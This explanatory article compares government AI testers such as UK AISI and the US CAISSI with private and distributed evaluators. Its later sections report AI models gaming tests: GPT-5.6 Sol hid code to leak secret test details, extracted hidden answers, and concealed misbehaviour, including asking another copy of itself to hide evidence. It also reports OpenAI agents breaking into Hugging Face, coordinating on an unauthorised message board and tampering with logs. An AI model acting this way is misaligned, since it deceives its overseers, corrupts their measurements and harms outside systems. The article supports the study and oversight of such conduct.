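# Independent and distributed AI evaluation as an alternative to government testing

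## What AI evaluation is and what government testers do

Independent and distributed AI evaluation is the testing of AI models by many separate parties, with no single body in charge. These parties include private testing organisations, academics who publish open test sets, security researchers who report flaws for a reward, and contestants in weekend competitions to trick chatbots. The usual alternative is a government tester, a public body that evaluates AI models, mostly by agreement with the companies that build them. Britain and the United States set up the first such bodies in 2023. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, counts eleven jurisdictions with an AI safety institute or similar body, including the EU, India and Singapore. Some open-source advocates and defensive accelerationists (people who want to speed up protective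 and decentralised technologies rather than put AI under central control) would prefer independent testers to do most of the testing.

### Evaluation, red teaming, audit

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, tends to do, or will do when someone tries to make it misbehave. The simplest kind is a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Testers can use it to compare models on equal terms.

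Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave in order to find its flaws. It takes a good deal of time from people, often specialists. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's tester, describes two methods in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of its first year. A red-teamer can work through the known steps of a particular crime, for example, and see how much the model helps with each. Or the red-teamer can start from a broad aim such as "make a lot of money" and see how far the model gets.

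An audit checks a developer's claims, controls and practices against a stated standard. An auditor may run evaluations, but may also ask who can copy the model's files and whether anyone reads the access logs. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight. These concern how a company runs itself rather than what its model can do.

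Pre-deployment testing is any testing of a model, by any method, before its public release. The timing matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download and run their trained parameters and the developer cannot recall the copies. A model can also gain abilities after release, when its developer connects it to web search or outsiders find a better way to prompt it, so UK AISI also tests models already on the market.

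### What goes into a hacking test and what comes out

Suppose testers want to know whether a new model could help someone break into a company's network. Under UK AISI's method, they write down a path to harm before prompting the model: who the attacker is, how skilled they are, and at which step the AI would make a difference. If the worry is an inexperienced attacker, the prompts should sound like one wrote them, and may come from recordings of real novices at work.

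UK AISI relies heavily on "capture the flag" challenges, in which testers hide a piece of text, the flag, in a target computer system and the model has to find it. The format works for many hacking skills and levels of difficulty, and a computer can mark the results because the model either produces the flag or does not.

A language model on its own only produces text, so testers wrap it in software called scaffolding, which prompts the model, gives it tools, and helps it recover from errors. They then try to get the model's best performance, a process called elicitation. They reword the prompts, adjust settings, and sometimes give the model extra training on similar problems or bypass the safeguards that would make it refuse. They keep the practice tasks separate from the scored tasks, because otherwise the score would partly measure how well they had tuned the setup to those particular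 tasks.

An evaluation produces a score and a baseline to compare it with. Suppose a model captures 30 out of 50 flags. That score means little on its own, but it is much more informative if the best earlier model captured 12 and a professional given the same time captured 35. UK AISI compares its results with those of other leading models or with human performance, using experts or novices depending on the type of attacker it is considering.

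A surprising number leads to more work. UK AISI's pilot scheme had three tiers:

- Automated tests cover many areas within a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a written report.
- If those show a worrying jump, staff spend another one to two weeks on hand-made elicitation, new attack strategies and some expert red teaming.
- The most serious cases get full red teaming and perhaps a human uplift study, which compares people who have the AI with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. This can take several weeks.

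A low score is weak evidence of safety. The testers may have failed to draw the ability out, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that performance can differ greatly between one area of hacking and another. AISI advised against making strong claims from automated tests alone, and thought the science was too young for anyone to certify a system as safe. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took a similar view of the field when it sought comments on draft guidance in early 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". So government testers, like private ones, produce evidence rather than certify safety, and somebody else has to decide what to do with that evidence.

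### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Its stated purpose is to give governments an empirical understanding of how safe the most advanced systems are. It tests systems for chemical, biological and cyber misuse, for effects on society such as the manipulation of people's beliefs, and for the ability to act autonomously. It also tests how strong their safeguards are.

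In about its first year, the institute published results on four large language models from major companies, ran several pre-deployment tests, and signed a memorandum of understanding with its American counterpart. It considered its evaluation team one of the largest in the world. It also released Inspect, the software it uses to write its tests, as open source, so any outside group can build on the same tools. This makes government and distributed testing slightly less distinct.

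The institute says that, as a state body, it can design tests using secret information about threat actors and specific routes to harm. Outsiders will find this advantage hard to copy. The institute has focused on models likely to match or beat the best existing ones, which it identifies partly by how much computing power went into training them. It concedes that this focus could miss dangerous systems of other kinds.

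UK AISI has a much larger budget than its American counterpart. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, puts the US centre's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's annual budget. That implies roughly $80 million a year for UK AISI.

### The US centre, now CAISSI

The US government's AI tester has had three names in three years, starting with the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* described the new center as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". In autumn 2026, it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after an executive order requiring the term "Super Intelligence" across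 the executive branch (Open Magazine, *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*, 2026).

The centre is part of NIST, within the Commerce Department. Its own page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists varied jobs. The centre is industry's main point of contact in government for testing. It leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, chiefly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models for weaknesses and hidden backdoors, helps write voluntary standards, and represents American interests abroad against what the page calls burdensome regulation.

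The Associated Press describes the centre as "tiny", and its leadership has been unsteady. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired them within days. The replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also served as acting director since.

CAISI gets access to unreleased models through voluntary agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first two in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. These gave NIST access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that they did not provide for public transparency about the tests. They also left out the other leading developers. On 5 May 2026 the centre added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and announced that it had renegotiated the older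 agreements to fit the new administration's priorities. Meta had still not joined in late June, when the White House was publicly urging it to do so, according to Hale's *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (2026).

The May announcement, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, also gives the best public measure of the centre's work, reporting more than 40 evaluations, some of them on state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased. Developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers could measure what the model could do rather than how often it refused. Experts from other agencies could take part, and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings.

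Most of that work is not public. The recent assessments of named models in NIST's list of the centre's output cover the Chinese open-weight systems DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. In a typical case, the company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and NIST (2026) published its assessment on 17 July, with a chart that placed American and Chinese models on a common scale of ability. A gain of 400 points on that scale multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so a model with an even chance of solving a task would succeed about ten times in eleven if it scored 400 points higher.

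The findings on safety were mixed. According to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, the model's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop hacking tools, and they blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the safeguards of the American models used for comparison. The model seemed to resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards) better than other Chinese open-weight models, though anyone who runs it on their own machines can get round the safeguards. The centre needs no company's permission for an assessment like this, and a well-equipped private group could download the same model and attempt the same assessment.

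### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Its third section gave officials 60 days to build two things, and put the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the electronic intelligence service) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in the lead. NIST has only a consulting role. In a letter of 26 June, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) noted this shift and asked the White House to let the NIST centre continue its work alongside the other agencies.

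The agencies had to develop a classified benchmarking process for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify. The process covers only hacking, so a model with alarming biology capabilities but mediocre hacking ability would not meet the order's threshold.

They also had to design a voluntary framework through which a developer can ask the government whether a model under development counts as covered, give the government access if it does, and help choose the "trusted partners" who receive the model early to strengthen their defences. The order makes the government's access subject to conditions on confidentiality, security and intellectual property. It also states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

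The order published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the government access to a model for at most 30 days before the developer intends to give it to "other trusted partners". Press accounts have been imprecise about this. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, described a window of up to 30 days before public release, but the order sets no interval between the partner stage and the public launch. The order also sets no minimum, so a company could offer the government four days and still be within the wording. By UK AISI's timings, a full 30 days is enough for the automated tests and the standard manual ones, but a deep investigation lasting several weeks would be hard to fit in. The Congressional Research Service listed too short a review among the order's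 possible gaps, along with companies that decline to take part and criteria that cover too few models.

A White House official told Reuters on 3 August that the tests were final, but gave no details of the metrics or of how results would be reported (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). Staff went through the framework with invited companies the next day. Public knowledge of the framework comes mainly from people briefed on those meetings, who spoke to reporters for Axios' *Scoop* (2026). By their account, it excludes open models and covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither phrase clearly. During a 30-day review before release, the models would be kept in high-security environments, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who used them. Officials from several agencies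 would share the review. The officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the finished product, which makes the test more realistic but leaves less time to fix any problems it finds.

The exclusion of open models may not last. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials at the same meeting told companies they were considering an extension to open-weight models.

The benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The White House also withheld the framework itself, although it is not classified, as Constantin noted in *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). It did not release the list of trusted partners or say whether foreign governments could be on it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that much of the industry knew as little as the public. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*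 (2026) found that the document was still unpublished on 10 September.

There is a decent case for hiding the test questions, since a developer could train a model on published ones, and hacking tasks may reveal real weaknesses. The danger in publishing the procedure is harder to see. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, whom Forlini quotes, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for so important a technology. While the procedure is secret, a small developer cannot work out in advance whether its model would count, and outside researchers cannot check whether the threshold is sensible.

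### Access, independence and authority

Three standards allow a fair comparison between a government office and a crowd of outsiders.

Access is what a tester can see. A tester with the least access uses the same chat window as any customer. Testers with more access may see versions without safeguards, the model's weights, and the developer's internal records. The 30-day window is also part of access, because a tester who has the complete model for four days may learn less than one who has a public model for a year.

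An independent tester is free from influence by both the developers it judges and those who would use its findings. A private firm that depends on developers' fees has an obvious conflict of interest. A public body that takes no money from developers may still answer to politicians with a stake in the result. Critics have raised this worry since CAISSI's staff began reporting informally to a White House office and the centre cut back its public reports.

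Authority is the power to compel a test or to act on its result. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has this kind of authority over cars in the United States. According to ABC News, it crashes cars into walls, shares the data with the public, and sets national vehicle safety standards. Executive Order 14409 gives no agency comparable power over AI models, although bills before Congress would require some pre-deployment evaluations.

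## Why some prefer many independent testers to one government tester

People who distrust central control of AI have written much more about who should build and own it than about who should test it. Readers often have to infer a preference for many testers from a general dislike of powerful central bodies. That inference can be wrong, because someone can want both open models and a strong government tester.

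### Defensive accelerationists

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, introduced defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He took the risks of AI seriously, including human extinction, but thought too many proposed remedies meant "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power" and hoping for the best. He wanted to speed up technologies that help people protect themselves without a central authority, such as faster vaccines, more secure phones and better tools for spotting false claims.

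Buterin might organise AI testing along the lines of Community Notes, a tool he admires. Users of the social network X write corrections to other people's posts, and an algorithm picks out the corrections that people across the political spectrum approve of. A similar scheme for AI would collect results from many testers and give most weight to the findings that rival camps accept. This is an extrapolation, because Buterin does not say in that essay or its sequel, *d/acc* (2025), who should test AI models.

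In the sequel he does say what regulation he would accept if dangerous AI turned out to be close. His first choice is legal liability for AI users, companies that offer AI as a service and AI developers. He also suggests liability for the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over, to give them a reason to secure it. Liability doesn't require a central tester, because a company that may have to pay for a disaster has a reason to buy good tests and can choose who runs them.

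If liability proved too weak, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, all signed a permission every week. This would be very strong central control, even with the power split three ways, so he does not oppose all central authority.

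Buterin returned to the subject on 28 November 2026 in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), which attacks a plan he attributes to the writer Scott Alexander. Under that plan, safety-minded AI companies would race ahead, pause just short of dangerous superintelligence, and work on making one AI safe. They would release it just before less careful rivals caught up. Outside testers might see very little of it until then. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) summarises his alternative as public access to models, distributed defences, cryptographic checks and oversight across borders. Public access would help independent testers a lot, but oversight across borders could easily involve governments.

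### Open-source advocates and the "normal technology" authors

Open-source advocates have mostly been defending the right to publish models. Masnick (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration had considered banning or limiting open-weight models, and that Nvidia had organised an open letter against the idea. Much of the industry signed, including OpenAI and Google a few days late. Anthropic was the main company that did not sign.

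Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) opens with a case for ownership. Its examples are a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language and a Swiss public consortium that has released a national model with its training data and code. Neither needed anyone's permission. Someone could accept this case and still want the US government's tester to have a much larger budget.

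In *An open letter to Dario*, the engineer Jake Gold (2026) asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to support a law requiring companies to release the weights of any model they offer to the public. Outsiders with enough computing power could then test each new model thoroughly from its first day on the market. The law would not cover internal and research models, and government testers could still have access to models before release.

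Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will probably spread over decades, as electricity did, and that governments should make society more resilient instead of restricting who can have advanced models. They come closer than Buterin to stating a view on testing, since both joined the 2024 call for a safe harbor to protect independent researchers. But protecting outside testers is compatible with having a government tester too.

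### The argument from concentrated power

Supporters of distributed testing argue that a body that decides which AI models are dangerous has some power over everyone who builds or uses them. Companies, politicians or the military may gain influence over that body, or its staff may make mistakes. If it is the only tester, nobody else is in a position to notice, so supporters think society should spread the work among many testers, who can contradict any that is mistaken or compromised.

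Buterin supports this mainly with the example of the Covid pandemic. He points out that the World Health Organization failed for years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne, and he warns that "the center is often itself the source of risk". With AI, he worries most about militaries, which he considers the most likely source of a superintelligence disaster. He expects governments to exempt their own militaries, and companies that work closely with them, from any safety rules. This concern is relevant to the current US system, in which the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered" under Executive Order 14409.

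Buterin also ran nine small polls on social media. In each, a majority preferred delaying advanced AI by ten years to letting a single group monopolise it, whether a company, a government or an international body. But the polls were about who should have the technology, not who should test it. A tester that can only publish a score has far less power to abuse than a monopolist, so the argument is strongest against a tester that can also block a release.

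Spreading power also does not solve the technical problem of controlling AI systems. The newsletter Platformer made this objection to an AI manifesto by Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, which it accused of redefining AI safety as a question of who holds power instead of whether people can control the systems they build. If nobody knows how to test for a certain kind of misbehaviour, twenty testers will miss it just as one would. Platformer also noted that Meta planned to spend $65 million in 2026 as part of a campaign against state AI regulation. Companies that want less oversight may find arguments for decentralisation useful.

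Private testers are open to influence too, especially if they depend on AI companies for their income. A crowd may also handle bad news poorly. In Buterin's own experience, decentralised groups are good at rewarding things they like and poor at dealing with harm. When he proposed letting people in an Ethereum funding scheme pay to reduce a project's grant, many of them hated the idea. He thinks this is why even very democratic organisations often leave such decisions to a central board.

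The difficulty is smaller when testers only look for flaws and someone else decides what to do about them. Many testers can report that a model helps with hacking without agreeing on whether the developer should withdraw it. But distributed testing does not determine who should make that decision.

### The fear of licensing

Open-source advocates worry more specifically that government testing before release could turn into licensing. A government might begin by inviting companies to submit models, then require them to do so, then set a pass mark. Developers would then need official permission to publish. Developers of open-weight models would struggle to meet the likely conditions because they cannot monitor everyone who uses their model, withdraw it after release, or stop people from removing its safeguards. If only closed models could get a licence, a few large companies would control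 the market.

In his 2023 essay, Buterin granted that licensing and similar rules might reduce the risk of extinction, but he feared they would also make a permanent, centralised dictatorship more likely.

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, shows how hard it is to write a rule that avoids the problem. It would have required safety measures, including testing, before the release of models that cost more than $100 million to train, or more than $10 million to adapt from an existing model. Buterin disagreed with the many critics who called the bill a threat to open source, because even Meta's large open model Llama 3 probably fell below the threshold. He objected that the threshold would soon be out of date. By the figure he cites, the Chinese company DeepSeek had already trained a leading model, V3, for $6 million. A threshold high enough to spare small open developers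 misses capable models that are cheap to train, and lowering it to cover those models would cover the small developers too.

The best reply is that a government can test a model without controlling its release. It could require tests and publish the results without setting a pass mark. The US centre assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2 after the weights were public, without needing to stop anyone from downloading them. The current US framework is voluntary and reportedly leaves out open models, which should reassure open-source advocates for now.

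Leaving open models out is risky because nobody can recall them once they are released. Mozilla estimates that open models reach a given level of ability about 4.4 months after closed ones, measured by the length of the tasks they can complete. If dangerous abilities follow the same pattern, one that testers first find in a closed model could appear in a model anyone can download within half a year. That makes early testing of open-weight models more valuable, even though their developers would find a release condition hardest to meet. The disagreement is partly about whether it is worse to allow the irreversible release of one dangerous model or to build a licensing system that a later government could misuse.

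### Many uses, many kinds of expertise

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or for fraud. The harm depends on how the person uses the email. They therefore want most defences against misuse to be outside the model, for example in the filters that catch fraudulent emails.

The same reasoning supports a wide range of testers. If the harm depends on where and how people use a model, a good test requires knowledge of that setting, and no single office can employ experts in every setting. For example, a nurse can spot a dangerous dosage that a security expert would miss, and a teacher knows how students cheat.

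Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, add that private groups tend to be more willing than government agencies to try unproven methods. They also expect the science to improve when several independent groups repeat the same test. There is some practical demand for help with evaluation. In Mozilla's survey, 18% of 1,411 respondents said evaluating or comparing models was a challenge.

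Some expertise, however, exists mainly inside governments. A test of whether a model can give detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon may draw on secret information about such weapons, and those who have it cannot share it with a university laboratory. Thurnherr and colleagues warn against exaggerating this obstacle. Much of the work on biological risk needs no security clearance, because testers can assess how well a model explains laboratory methods or helps a user fix a failed experiment.

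Gaps in coverage are probably a more serious problem than secrecy. If twenty groups each chose what to test, fifteen might build coding tests, because these are cheap and a computer can mark them, and none might run a slow, expensive study of whether novices can follow a model's instructions in a laboratory. No group would be responsible for running that study. Soon after Buterin's first essay, the physicist Michael Nielsen raised a related problem in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023). He described safety as a public good that markets supply too little of, and said Buterin had not explained who would supply the rest.

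Buterin's experience with Ethereum suggests that maintaining a healthy variety takes effort. One program, Prysm, once ran on more than 70% of the relevant part of the network, so a single bug could have caused widespread trouble. Its share fell below 45% only because the community deliberately worked to reduce it. A varied set of AI testers would probably also need someone to track what nobody was testing, pay for the missing work, and discourage needless duplication. Some duplication is useful, since a result that three groups reach separately is more convincing than one group's result.

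### Methods that anyone can check

Other people can rerun a test when the tester publishes its questions, code and scoring rules. They may find a question with a wrong answer, or a setup that favours one company's model. If the tester publishes only a verdict, they have to trust it, and people who distrust the government or an AI company have little reason to. Public methods therefore have an advantage over a classified benchmark such as the one that Executive Order 14409 requires.

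This is a good argument for openness, but a weaker one for having many testers. A government office can publish its methods, as the UK AI Security Institute did with its Inspect software, and many private firms would be little easier to check than a single tester if they all kept their methods secret.

Some test details also should not be published. A thorough test for biological weapons might list the steps where attackers usually get stuck, along with the correct solutions, and so serve as a partial manual. Developers can also train a model on published questions, deliberately or by accident, which makes the scores meaningless. Checking for this requires a record of the training data, which companies seldom release. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the training data information required by the standard definition of open-source AI. An outsider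 who downloads the weights therefore cannot rule out that the model was trained on the test.

A compromise is to publish the method and some sample questions, and let a second group inspect the rest in confidence. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic tool Buterin is enthusiastic about, may eventually help too. They let someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it, for instance that they are a citizen of a country without revealing which citizen. In principle, a tester could use one to prove that it had scored a model correctly while keeping the questions secret, though the proof would not show that the questions were good.

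### Dividing the work by type of test

Thurnherr and colleagues ask who should develop each test, rather than choosing between a government tester and independent ones. Their memo is about designing tests, although they note that the people who run a test or interpret its results often need to know how it was designed.

They compare four ways to develop tests. A government institute can develop a test alone, which protects secrets and keeps the work independent of AI companies, but this costs a lot and doesn't help other testers grow. It can work with outside contractors, who bring specialist skills but take effort to coordinate. Public bodies or AI companies can give grants to third parties, who are free to experiment but harder to supervise. AI companies can also develop tests themselves, cheaply and with great expertise, but they have an obvious interest in favorable results.

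To choose among these, a government would first ask who has the skills, money, secret information and model access needed to develop the test. It would then ask which of them could do it fastest, and which are independent enough given how serious the risk is. A candidate with a conflict of interest might still be acceptable if officials could easily verify its work. Speed matters more when a threat is urgent and no adequate test exists.

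The memo applies this method to three examples:

| What the test measures | What its developers need | Who should develop it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced bioweapons, even after determined attempts to get past its safeguards | Classified information, government weapons experts and extensive access to the model | Government institutes, in-house |
| Whether a model helps people towards a biological weapon with unclassified information | Biology expertise, and usually no special access | Several third parties with grants, and perhaps AI companies under a legal duty |
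| Whether a model helps with hacking, using only its ordinary inputs and outputs | Security expertise, which exists inside and outside government | Several third parties with grants, and perhaps AI companies under a legal duty |

Outsiders could develop two of these three tests, so the memo supports a good deal of distributed testing, even for serious threats. But public bodies would provide much of the money and check the quality of the work. The answers also depend on judgments about risk that, according to the memo, researchers have not studied enough. The memo's contributors include staff of the UK AI Security Institute and the private evaluation groups Apollo Research and SecureBio, so some work for organisations that could benefit from such an arrangement.

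The memo argues for a wider market partly because a government institute can lose its funding and become a "single point of failure". That concern is reasonable for the US centre, given its small budget and frequent changes of director. To help outside evaluators grow, governments could share testing software, accredit good evaluators and temporarily take on some of their legal liability. They could also negotiate with AI companies on evaluators' behalf, so that evaluators would not have to please a company to get access to its models.

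Such help also has risks. If officials sound too certain about which tests they want, evaluators may stop trying others and lose some of the variety that made them useful.

### Private evaluators inside the AI companies

Another proposal would place private evaluators inside the leading AI companies, with the government's backing. Normally, a few of them would work at each company, read its internal messages and logs, and question its managers. After a serious incident, they would investigate and report their findings to officials. Supporters think this is necessary because companies make many risky decisions, such as how to train the next model, long before there is a finished product to test.

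Supporters of the plan prefer private staff to officials partly because the US government has few people with the right skills. Its agencies are also competing for control of AI policy, and expertise that one agency builds may be wasted if another wins, whereas a private evaluator can work for either. Evaluators already know many of the companies' safety researchers, who might say much less in front of an intelligence officer. Supporters also make the libertarian argument that stationing officials permanently in a private company would be a serious intrusion, and that a private organisation puts some distance between the company and the state. That argument could appeal to a defensive accelerationist, although the plan serves government oversight.

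The evaluators' good relations with the companies are also the main weakness of the plan. People who have lunch with a company's staff every day may become reluctant to embarrass them. Rotating the evaluators and having more organisations to choose from would help, but few organisations today could do the whole job. The plan would also still need a competent government body to supervise the evaluators.

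The evaluators would also have little power of their own, because they would supply information and officials would decide whether to act on it. The version that could be set up most quickly would rely on White House pressure instead of a law, so a later administration could drop it just as quickly.

The companies have already taken some steps in this direction. According to Gold, on 12 September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded third-party evaluators and asked governments to require the same of every other frontier company. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed within hours. Without such a requirement, a company that has volunteered can later narrow what its evaluators see. By 19 November, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, was calling OpenAI's new evaluators "somewhat embedded".

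## How private evaluation organisations test models, and how their findings compare with government tests

Embedded evaluators are a recent experiment. Private testers have mostly worked from outside the AI companies, for days or weeks at a time, on terms they negotiate with each company. A few organisations do much of the work on severe risks, and they specialise:

- METR, a non-profit, measures how long a task a model can complete without human help. It began as a team called ARC Evals and took its present name in December 2023, according to METR's *Updates*. It now also investigates how AI companies use their own models.
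- Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model pursues aims of its own and hides this from the people supervising it.
- Epoch AI runs many benchmarks and combines the scores into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index.
- SecureBio tests whether models can help with dangerous biology, for instance by solving problems in virology experiments.
- Irregular, a security company, gives models hacking challenges and simulated networks to attack.

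These organisations can't easily replace one another. If only METR has tested a model, the public knows almost nothing about the model's ability to help with a biological weapon.

METR publishes the most detail about how it works. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen evaluation reports on particular models since March 2023. METR worked with the developer on twelve of them and without any company on the other three, which were all on Chinese models.

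### One engagement, from contract to publication

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, in June 2026 went through all the usual steps, and some of them went badly.

METR worked with OpenAI under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text before METR could publish it (METR, 2026). METR doesn't accept payment for such work, though developers give it free use of their models. The agreements also affect METR's internal practices. In February, it described how it sorts information into six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). Only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

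OpenAI then gave METR access to the finished model and to a "railfree" version, presumably without the usual guardrails. METR used both through OpenAI's programming interface and did not receive the model's files. It could also read the raw chain of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. OpenAI supplied instructions for setting up its coding tool, Codex, and updated its answers to a METR questionnaire about risk.

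For the test itself, METR chose its standard set of software tasks, Time Horizon 1.1. Each task has a length, measured by how long a skilled person would need to do it. METR looks for the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and calls this the model's 50% time horizon. In simplified form, it fits this curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If b is 1, the model has a one in five chance on a task four times as long as its horizon. The horizon estimate for a strong model depends heavily on the longest tasks, because the model completes most of the short ones.

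METR also had to draw out GPT-5.6 Sol's full ability. It ran the model in ReAct, a simple scaffold in which a model alternates between reasoning and using tools. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden method to get a better score. In one task, it hid code in its trial submissions that revealed information about the secret tests METR would use to mark its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than it had with any other public model in the same scaffold.

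The result then depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating:

| How METR counts attempts with cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. Discarding the suspect attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks, where it most needed data. The usual method gives the most sensible number, but it may underestimate the model's ability, since a model that cheated on a task might have been able to complete it without cheating.

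METR considered none of the three estimates robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion may well be right, but it relied little on METR's own measurement.

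OpenAI had told METR about internal incidents in which the model concealed its misbehaviour, including attempts to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR found this somewhat reassuring, reasoning that if OpenAI could catch these incidents, it would probably also catch something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. This argument gets weaker as models improve. A later model with no visible misbehaviour might be better behaved, or it might have learned to avoid detection. METR said that an ordinary test before release could not settle which was true, because that would take deep access to the company's internal systems.

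Finally, OpenAI reviewed the draft. The two had informally agreed that the company would check only for confidential information, and METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability". It published a summary on 26 June.

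The terms of this last step vary widely. For a review in October 2026, Anthropic had the right to veto publication. For an assessment in November, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could tell readers that Anthropic had done so and whether the redactions mattered to the findings. The second arrangement is much better for readers because they at least know when the case they are seeing is incomplete.

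Company review has not stopped METR from publishing criticism. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February report on the risks of automating AI research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model, which METR considered weak evidence for reasons including its sample size and framing. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

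### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In 2026, METR increasingly checked AI companies as well as their models. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot exercise it ran on the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

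OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit that works on AI safety, to find out how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The visit was planned for two days, but the data had gaps and OpenAI invited them back twice. They examined the agents' messages to one another and the transcripts of their work.

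The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face directly, not one or two as outsiders had believed. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents found a way to cheat on every ExploitGym task within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the scoring worked. They had some reason to worry about it because, by the investigators' estimate, 30 to 40% of the target programs were impossible to exploit in the intended way, and the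 instructions ruled out other ways.

The investigation had serious limits, many of them set by OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported that the company restricted it to events between 7 and 13 July, which excluded earlier incidents during training and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reproduces the opening of METR's account, adds that OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were out of scope. The investigators could not run experiments on the model responsible for most of the activity because OpenAI had deactivated it and blocked access to it.

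noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7% of the transcripts the team examined were spoofed. The three team members had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI models to analyse it, mostly GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a minor part in the incident. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with an innocent-looking description, and the AI analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. The team noticed that mistake, but could not have checked every transcript by hand.

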